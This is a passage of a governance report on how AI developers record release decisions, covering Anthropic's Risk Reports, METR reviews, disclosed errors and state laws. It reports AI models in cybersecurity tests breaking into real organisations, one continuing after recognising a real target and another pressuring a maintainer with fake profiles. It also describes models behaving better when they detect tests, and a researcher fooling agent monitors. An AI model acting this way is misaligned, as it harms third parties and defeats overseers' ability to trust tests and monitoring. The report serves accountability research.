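The events of 2026 can be read as evidence that OpenAI's process works. Its researchers found and reported serious faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and stopped a major launch before any customer was harmed. The company had also acted on its own findings before the summer's publicity, when it withdrew the model that posted results on GitHub. It halted training of its best models for 11 days without a court order, even though the halt was expensive.

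The other reading is that the process worked only because of the public incidents. According to the employees, before July a release date was enough reason for OpenAI to override a warning. By 28 September, OpenAI had apologised for a breach of another company, several states were investigating it, and its new safeguards had just failed to contain a model in training. A review had also found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been very hard to defend that week. OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by withholding the model, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and already on sale.

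The second reading explains the timing better, but publicity alone could not have exposed the fault. OpenAI also needed working tests and researchers willing to report the results. Most likely, the company already had people who could find such a fault, and the events of the summer made its leaders more willing to give up a launch because of it.

Another difference between the two warnings is that the researchers in September could show that one model scored worse than another, while the employees who wrote the emails had pointed to something nobody was measuring. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that it will act on a bad score, but weak evidence that it would now delay tests because two employees thought the monitoring inadequate. Better evidence would be a case in which staff made that kind of objection, with a launch date already set and no recent scandal, and executives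 recorded their decision and reasons.

Some staff remained unconvinced after the November changes. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources were anonymous, and their number does not show how common these views were. Executives who seemed out of touch may also not have heard about the risks, or may have heard and disagreed. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases.

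According to Mills, some people at the companies and in the wider research community were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse of the models, but the July agents did their damage while a model was still internal. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping models internal would also remove the release decision, along with the system card and the main occasion when anyone has to sign. Unless companies kept equally full records of decisions about internal use, outsiders would know less about the models that most worried staff than about the models that were released.

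## Anthropic's risk reports and the errors it disclosed

Anthropic publishes more about its release reasoning than other large developers, and its policy covers some models that only its own staff use. It has reported mistakes that nobody outside the company had noticed. Anthropic wrote nearly all of this record, though METR has reviewed parts of it since 2025 and disputed some of the reasoning.

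### What a Risk Report contains

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports when version 3 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, took effect on 24 February 2026. Under version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes one every three to six months.

A system card describes a model at its launch, while a Risk Report covers every model that is publicly available on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. It also covers any internal model that could pose much greater risks of sabotage or of speeding up AI research than the models in earlier reports. In the report, Anthropic describes its tests and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk of each kind of catastrophe, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

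Anthropic asks staff to look for weaknesses in each draft Risk Report. Their feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve it, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Under this rule, the people who approve a report should see staff criticism of it, even if they then reject that criticism, whereas Google's leaders may never have seen the advice of the two reviewers who opposed Bard.

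Each report must also reconsider past approvals, which few developers promise to do in public. If Anthropic started using a risky model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has since learned.

But Anthropic publishes the reports on a schedule, and a model can be on sale for months before one covers it. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a new public model only if it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A Risk Report is therefore better evidence of the company's thinking over a given period than of what someone knew on the day a model launched.

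The public version has redactions, and Anthropic must disclose that each one exists. The contents page of its February report, for instance, has an entry for "[Appendix redacted]". At least 200 employees receive the full text and can compare it with the public version. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full text. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information was very sensitive and the company was growing.

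### Who reviews the reports

Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions that would prevent a reader from judging its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. That happens if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

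The company has revised this definition twice since February. In July it clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if research would have made half its usual progress this year without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to normal, they would have doubled the pace, but overall progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend gives little sign of that. Outside review would remain optional in this case.

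Since April the Trust has also been able to request a review. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) pointed out that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

METR has nevertheless reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments, and its criticism has become sharper. METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR did not think the February report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The conclusion could still be right, but readers would have to take more of it on trust than Anthropic had suggested.

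METR (2026) explained that it issued this review in two versions because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Outside review can thus lead to a better record, or at least take account of one. It has been less useful for decisions about particular models because of its timing. METR published the review on 8 May, 73 days after the new policy took effect, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 in the meantime. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists two reviews of the August report, published on 20 October and 5 November, ten and twelve weeks after the report. However, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary on 22 September.

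### From test result to release: Claude Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is an example of how a test result informs a judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research would cross a threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic would then have to make a written case about the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own.

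The tests no longer settled whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Its determination that the model had not crossed the threshold therefore rested partly on opinion.

Anthropic also wrote a sabotage report for Opus 4.6, which it published on 10 February, after the model's system card. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable. This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain result, since Anthropic did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

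METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to its questions (METR, 2026). It found the evidence generally clear but doubted the reasoning in several places. It disagreed most about the alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better.

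The effect can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in only 1% of them. Testers running 200 trials should expect two failures, compared with ten in 200 tasks in ordinary use. Even if the testers reported their results accurately, the people approving the release would think the model misbehaved a fifth as often as it really did.

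In this sense, part of the evidence about the model comes from the model itself. Anthropic's policy addresses a more extreme case, in which AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might manipulate it. The policy recommends that the whole industry meet very high standards of evidence in that case, but Anthropic does not promise to meet them if other developers do not.

The tests have since become less informative. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report. When most new models score near the top of a test, it cannot distinguish a model just below a threshold from one just above it, so even more depends on opinion.

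### Errors found after the fact

Anthropic first reported departures from its own policy in October 2024, after reviewing the policy's first year. It listed four:

| Departure | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | It extended the interval to six months |
| Staff replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy, and arguably should have updated the policy as well | It promised to clarify ambiguous rules in advance |
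| Some tests left out basic ways to get a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step | It began to track these gaps |
| Tests in one field were not designed to provide the required margin for models trained with six times as much computing | It changed the policy to acknowledge that it could not predict so precisely |

Anthropic judged that all four errors posed minimal risk, and it did not identify any release that it had approved without knowing of them. The third is the most relevant to a release decision, and Anthropic's internal Capability Report had disclosed that gap.

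The first and last responses changed the rule to fit what staff had done. That may have been right, since Anthropic thought the shorter deadline led to rushed tests. But anyone who later checks the company's compliance will use the easier standard.

Anthropic disclosed a more serious error in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. For eleven months, it had run contractors' conversations with its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The conversations included 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). After it noticed the gap, Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February.

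That verdict was reached without knowledge of the defect. Nobody had found the problem, so there was no warning to soften. If the people who approved the February report read that the filters were working, that information was wrong for a large group of users. The danger was probably limited because contractors are easier to identify than anonymous members of the public, but the error shows that a safeguard can be missing for almost a year even at a company that writes at length about its safeguards.

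Anthropic also reported faults in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card is dated 7 April 2026. A training fault is harder to deal with than a missing filter, which a company can switch back on in a day. Correcting what a model has learned may mean training it again, and the fault may also have distorted the tests that staff relied on to approve the model. To judge an earlier approval, an investigator would need the date staff found the fault and a list of the models it affected.

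Anthropic dates its smaller corrections. On 8 April, it noted in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that it had removed a quotation that actually came from Opus 4.6. Unlike Google's index of model cards, a dated changelog lets readers work out what the public could have known on a given day.

### The breaches disclosed on 30 July

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access and that everything was a simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

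In four test runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in every run that the system was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

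The table lists the breaches alongside Anthropic's releases. The date for Opus 4.7 comes from All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026). The other model dates are those of Anthropic's system cards, including the *System Card* (2026) for each of Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Had Anthropic found the breaches? |
|---|---|---|
| April, day not given | Earliest incidents | No |
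| 16 April | Release of Opus 4.7 | No |
| 28 May | System card for Opus 4.8 | No |
| 9 June | System card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No |
| 30 June | System card for Sonnet 5 | No |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models breached Hugging Face | No |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its test transcripts and stops all cyber tests | It had found signs of possible internet access |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies all three incidents; system card for Opus 5 | Yes |
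| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations | Yes |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account | Yes |

The earliest incidents occurred in April and were discovered 85 to 114 days later, depending on the exact day they occurred. Anthropic stated that neither it nor Irregular had known about the internet connection before the July review. By that account, Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 after the first breach and before anyone at the company knew of it. Opus 4.7 may have come out before or after the first breach.

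The Opus 5 system card has the same date as the discovery, so the dates do not show whether the people who approved the release had heard about the transcripts. Anthropic did not mention the release in its account of the incidents.

An earlier rating can carry over to a new model. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying traits. Three weeks later, in the August report, Anthropic raised its general rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It explained in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the incidents had made it less certain. Anthropic might well have released Opus 5 under either rating, but any error in Fable 5's rating would also have affected Opus 5's.

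Anthropic had evidence of the breaches all along in the transcripts that recorded the models' actions and reasoning, and it acknowledged that it could have reviewed these more thoroughly. Spot checks would probably have missed the breaches, because they involved only six of the 141,006 runs the company eventually examined. Someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A search for signs of internet access found them within two days, and Anthropic could have run one in April if it had thought to question the internet connection.

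Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about where they were. That description fits the research model, which stopped, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, since that model continued after recognising a real system. Anthropic also conceded that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour. The model had noted early on that publishing it on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

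On 31 August Anthropic announced new rules for outside testers and changes to containment and monitoring. It was also moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026).

### The company chooses what to disclose

The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The public might never have learned of them if Anthropic had kept quiet, and the same is probably true of the missing filters. Such admissions are fairly strong evidence because they embarrass the company and, in the case of the filters, contradict its earlier claims. They also help other developers, whom Anthropic urged to search their own transcripts.

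A developer that punished itself for every public admission of error would soon have a reason to stop looking for errors. If one company discloses eight of its ten serious errors and another discloses one of ten, the first will look more careless. Critics who want more disclosure therefore have reason to give some credit for it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi's commentary on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, gives such credit. He was grateful for alarming information that Anthropic did not have to reveal, provided the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

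Outsiders cannot easily check that condition. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The 200 employees with the full text can spot a misleading redaction, but they are less able to spot an error that the draft never mentioned, such as the missing filters in February.

Anthropic also controls what its reports emphasize. The Next Web observed that most coverage of the 186-page August report led with the change in the alignment rating rather than the contractors' conversations.

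In their first letter about the breaches, members of Congress also raised a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). During the institute's own test, Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project. An outside tester with its own access produced this record, and Anthropic did not decide whether the public heard about the incident.

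Anthropic's reply did not satisfy the members. In a follow-up, the Office of Rep. Casar called Anthropic's unwillingness to provide the requested information "deeply concerning". The members asked for a complete timeline, the results of experiments on what the models had believed, and METR's full findings. They also noted that Anthropic began its review only two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letters are political documents, and some of the withheld material may have concerned the victims. Still, the request for a complete timeline is reasonable, because Anthropic gave exact dates for its response but only a month for the first breach.

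### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can ask for material that the company did not think to include in a report, which is the main thing a reviewer of finished documents cannot do.

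Anthropic had already tried something similar in early 2026, when a METR researcher spent three weeks there with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. METR (2026) reported that the researcher, acting as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. Anthropic's description of its monitors would probably not have revealed either finding.

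An Anthropic employee started that project, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which discusses some of the findings as part of a pilot study of several developers. The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. METR still cautioned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

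Progress since September is easier to see at OpenAI, which named its four groups of assessors on 16 November and described what each would examine. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no new embedded work at Anthropic, though another evaluator may have started some. It also includes no review of the July breaches, although *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said on 31 August that Anthropic was planning one with METR. By then METR had already published its review of OpenAI's incident.

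Anthropic's policy lets outside reviewers of its Risk Reports publish concerns about the company's conduct during a review, as long as they protect confidential information. Embedded evaluators would need the same freedom, as well as access to a model's test results before launch. METR has been free to criticise in its reviews of the Risk Reports, but those reviews have arrived months after the reasoning they examined.

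## Laws that require release records, and how courts and inquiries use them

Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its own policy, but since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish some of the same information whenever they release a model. New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed similar laws. These laws mostly require companies to report to outsiders. Apart from the European rules, they do little to make a company record who objected to a release and why it went ahead, so courts and investigators still rely heavily on whatever messages staff happened to write.

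### What California requires at release

California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws. The framework must describe how the company reviews test results and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The company chooses the procedure but can face a penalty of up to $1 million for not following it. OpenAI's commitment to put its advisory group's reasoning in writing, for example, is arguably now a legal duty.

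The developer must also publish a report, which can be a system card, by the time it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outsiders took part, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. If a law like this had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could not legally have waited weeks to publish the first card or left out the results of its dangerous-capability tests. Labelling the model "experimental" would probably not have exempted it, because SB 53's exemption covers access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and many members of the public were simply using Gemini.

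A summary does not have to mention disagreement. In the invented case, a developer could publish the manager's mild line and leave out the tester's figure and any opinion of hers that the model was not ready. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Executives who had seen only the manager's line could try to rely on that exemption, but this might fail if a court treated the tester's knowledge as the company's.

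The record-keeping rule is also narrow. A developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule does not cover the tester's transcripts or her manager's first draft, because they were never part of a published document.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or escapes control. GPT-4o's flattery and the romantic conversations that Meta's chatbots had with children would fall outside that definition.

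### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text and removed a duty that would have been very useful to investigators. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 had required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The new version requires only summaries and five years' retention of redacted material. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider further reporting requirements,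 so regulators could restore part of what the legislature removed.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the first state to require independent annual audits of large developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, describes any material departures and the reasons for them, and assesses whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the rules. An auditor could ask for the review body's reasoning on each release and compare its date with the launch date.

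The auditor must have access to all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the company may stop the auditor from copying documents or taking notes, and the public receives a redacted report. The auditor judges compliance, so a company that faithfully followed its procedure could pass even if it made a poor decision.

The European Union asks for the fullest account of a release decision. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document their tests and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, when that justification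 would no longer hold, and how the company decided to proceed. The developer must also record key decisions in its risk assessment. OpenAI closely follows this chapter in promising to record the conditions under which a justification might fail.

Even the European code doesn't expressly require a developer to record arguments it rejected, and the public may see only a summary of the report.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
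|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Report due at release | Public report, by release | Public report, by release | Public report, by release, with machine-readable summaries | Report to the AI Office, by release; up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim version |
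| Retention | Redacted material, five years | Redacted material, five years | Redacted material, five years; audit report, while a model is in use plus five years | Ten years after release |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| False statements | Banned, with a good-faith exemption | Same | Same | Fines for misleading information given to the Commission |
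| Audit | None | None | Every year | No annual audit; outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold for large developers, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules may worry its executives more than the fine.

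### When an incident must be reported

The three state laws apply their incident deadlines only to a "critical safety incident". The term covers death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, actual catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The last category excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

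It is therefore unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would count. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the answer would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much that increased the risk. If it did count, California's deadline would have been 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. OpenAI had told the public by 21 July.

The state laws would probably not have made OpenAI tell the Australian government about the Medicare access any sooner. Access to a website rarely meets the laws' definition of an incident, and developers report incidents to state officials, with no general duty to tell the victim.

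The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois can start when a developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical incident has happened, which may be before it has formally classified the event. A company could argue that it knew nothing until its senior managers did, but a court might count from when the on-call staff saw the facts. Companies therefore have a reason to alert senior managers quickly.

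*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a much broader system. Developers would also report near misses and cases where their internal review procedures failed or were not followed. Under that system, an agent that reached the internet in May and harmed nobody would have been worth reporting. The states chose a narrower definition, which spares officials many minor reports, but they may learn of a weakness only after it has caused serious harm.

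Outsiders will learn little from the reports companies do file, because all three states exempt them from public-records requests and will instead publish anonymous, combined figures each year. California's first figures are due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028, and Illinois's in 2029.

### The anonymous channel under SB 53

SB 53 also requires a large developer to give some staff a way to report problems anonymously. It works as follows:

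1. An employee may use the channel if her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
2. She must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Failure to follow its own framework counts.
3. She submits her information without giving her name.
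4. Each month, the company tells her how its investigation is going and what it has done in response.
5. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

One member of OpenAI's old board heard about the India test informally from an employee. Under a rule like the fifth step, a written report of the missing review could have reached all the directors.

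But a report might reach the directors too late to affect a launch. Suppose a tester files a report 14 days before a release, and the company shares such reports with its directors once every 91 days. If the two dates are unrelated, there is only about a 15% chance that the directors see the report before the launch. A company can share reports sooner, and a careful one would do so when a report concerned a model it was about to release. The law does not require the company to do this, or to delay the release while it investigates.

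The channel also excludes many of the people who objected in earlier cases. A member of the team that thought GPT-4o felt off would probably not qualify, because her job concerned the chatbot's tone. California's general whistleblower law still protects staff outside the covered group.

A covered employee may also report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone with authority over her, but newspapers are not among the listed recipients. If the company punishes her for reporting and she sues, she must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge considering a temporary order must take into account the effect on other staff who might speak up. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring may have been protected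 for sending those emails, if their jobs qualified and they reasonably believed the danger was serious enough.

Illinois copied the channel almost word for word. Its law exempts employees' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the exemption refers to section 30, apparently by mistake, since the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended. New York's Act has no such channel.

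### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If the companies carry it out, they could have auditors more than a year before Illinois requires them. None of the state laws requires a board committee.

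The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but it could have some indirect legal effect. A company that falsely told customers it was complying might face a deception claim, much as California now claims that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Critics invoked SB 53 within weeks of it taking effect. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and rated it High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour at that level, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place.

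OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card published with the model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

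The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI published its clarification before the complaint, so the company did not invent it as a defence. But the system card does not show whether the advisory group applied that interpretation when it reviewed the model, or whether someone adopted it after the safeguards turned out to be missing. The group's dated reasoning should show which. SB 53's good-faith exemption may not help OpenAI, because it covers statements, and the penalty for failing to follow a framework has no equivalent exemption.

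California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official action on the complaint appears to have become public since. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said SB 53 basically asks a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it. The case gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can break.

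### How lawyers obtain records

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. This process, called discovery, produced the depositions about OpenAI's safety board in *Musk v. Altman* and the staff messages in New Mexico's case against Meta. Officials can often subpoena documents before they sue.

A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must also stop deleting relevant material, even if it normally deletes old messages after a month. Lawyers often send a letter so that there is no doubt when this duty began. On 3 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states sent such a letter to Altman. They listed 11 categories of material to preserve and warned that a court could punish OpenAI if it failed to do so. They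 also demanded that the company not punish whistleblowers.

One category was any concern, complaint or recommendation about additional safeguards for testing, including more human monitoring. The two employees' emails and the executives' reply, which became public eight weeks later, fit that category. If OpenAI still had them in August, it could not safely have deleted them afterwards.

The main exception to discovery is lawyer-client privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential communications in which it seeks or receives legal advice. A related rule covers material prepared for a lawsuit. Neither makes the underlying facts secret. A test result does not become privileged because an engineer sends it to a lawyer, and the engineer can still have to testify about what she found. But the lawyer's opinion on that result usually is privileged. In a case like GPT-4 Turbo, the best record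 might be a written opinion on whether the model needed review. OpenAI could probably have withheld such an opinion from investigators unless it had given up the privilege, for instance by relying on the advice in court.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the states' consumer cases

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. Adam died by suicide that April after prolonged conversations with ChatGPT, according to WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). His parents allege that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing to a week to launch before a Google event, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused the death and argued that Adam misused it.

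The allegation about Altman goes beyond what OpenAI staff told the Washington Post in 2024 about the test week. Emails from April and May 2024 could show whether anyone asked for a delay and who refused.

Even if the parents prove that Altman refused, they would still have to connect the short test week to their son's death. That would be hard because the reported tests did not concern conversations with suicidal teenagers. A later version of the complaint makes a more direct claim, that OpenAI relaxed its instructions on conversations about suicide in the year before Adam died. Somebody must have approved such changes, and a record of the approval would show what that person considered.

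In June 2026, 42 states also subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on how ChatGPT keeps users engaged, how it treats minors, and its tendency to flatter, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The messages in which OpenAI's testers discussed sycophancy before the April 2025 update seem to fall within that demand. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June on ten counts, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, said at a news conference that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). To prove that, Florida would need to show more than that someone disagreed with a release. "Suppressed" could mean that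 a manager deleted a warning or that an executive read it and went ahead with the release.

By November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press. The company replied that it had built protections for children into the product and would continue to improve it.

### Investigations after the Hugging Face breach

Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California subpoenaed the company at the end of September, and Attorney General Rob Bonta sued it on 16 November. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test experimental models under strict control.

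Bonta's office also complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which quotes the complaint from another outlet. If that is accurate, the state sued without seeing the internal emails that would best show what executives knew. The state also said that OpenAI had admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times in testing but had not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

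OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to share information with the attorney general. Both descriptions of its conduct could be true, because a company can publish a lot about how its agents behaved while handing over very little about how its managers behaved. In discovery, a judge can settle such a dispute by ordering OpenAI to produce specific documents or justify withholding them.

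The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, but the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change how it tests models, which could cost far more.

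California has another source of authority over OpenAI. When Bonta approved the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked him to revisit the agreement because of evidence from *Musk v. Altman*, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Testimony from one lawsuit can thus give officials a reason to reopen another matter, even if the party who brought the lawsuit loses.

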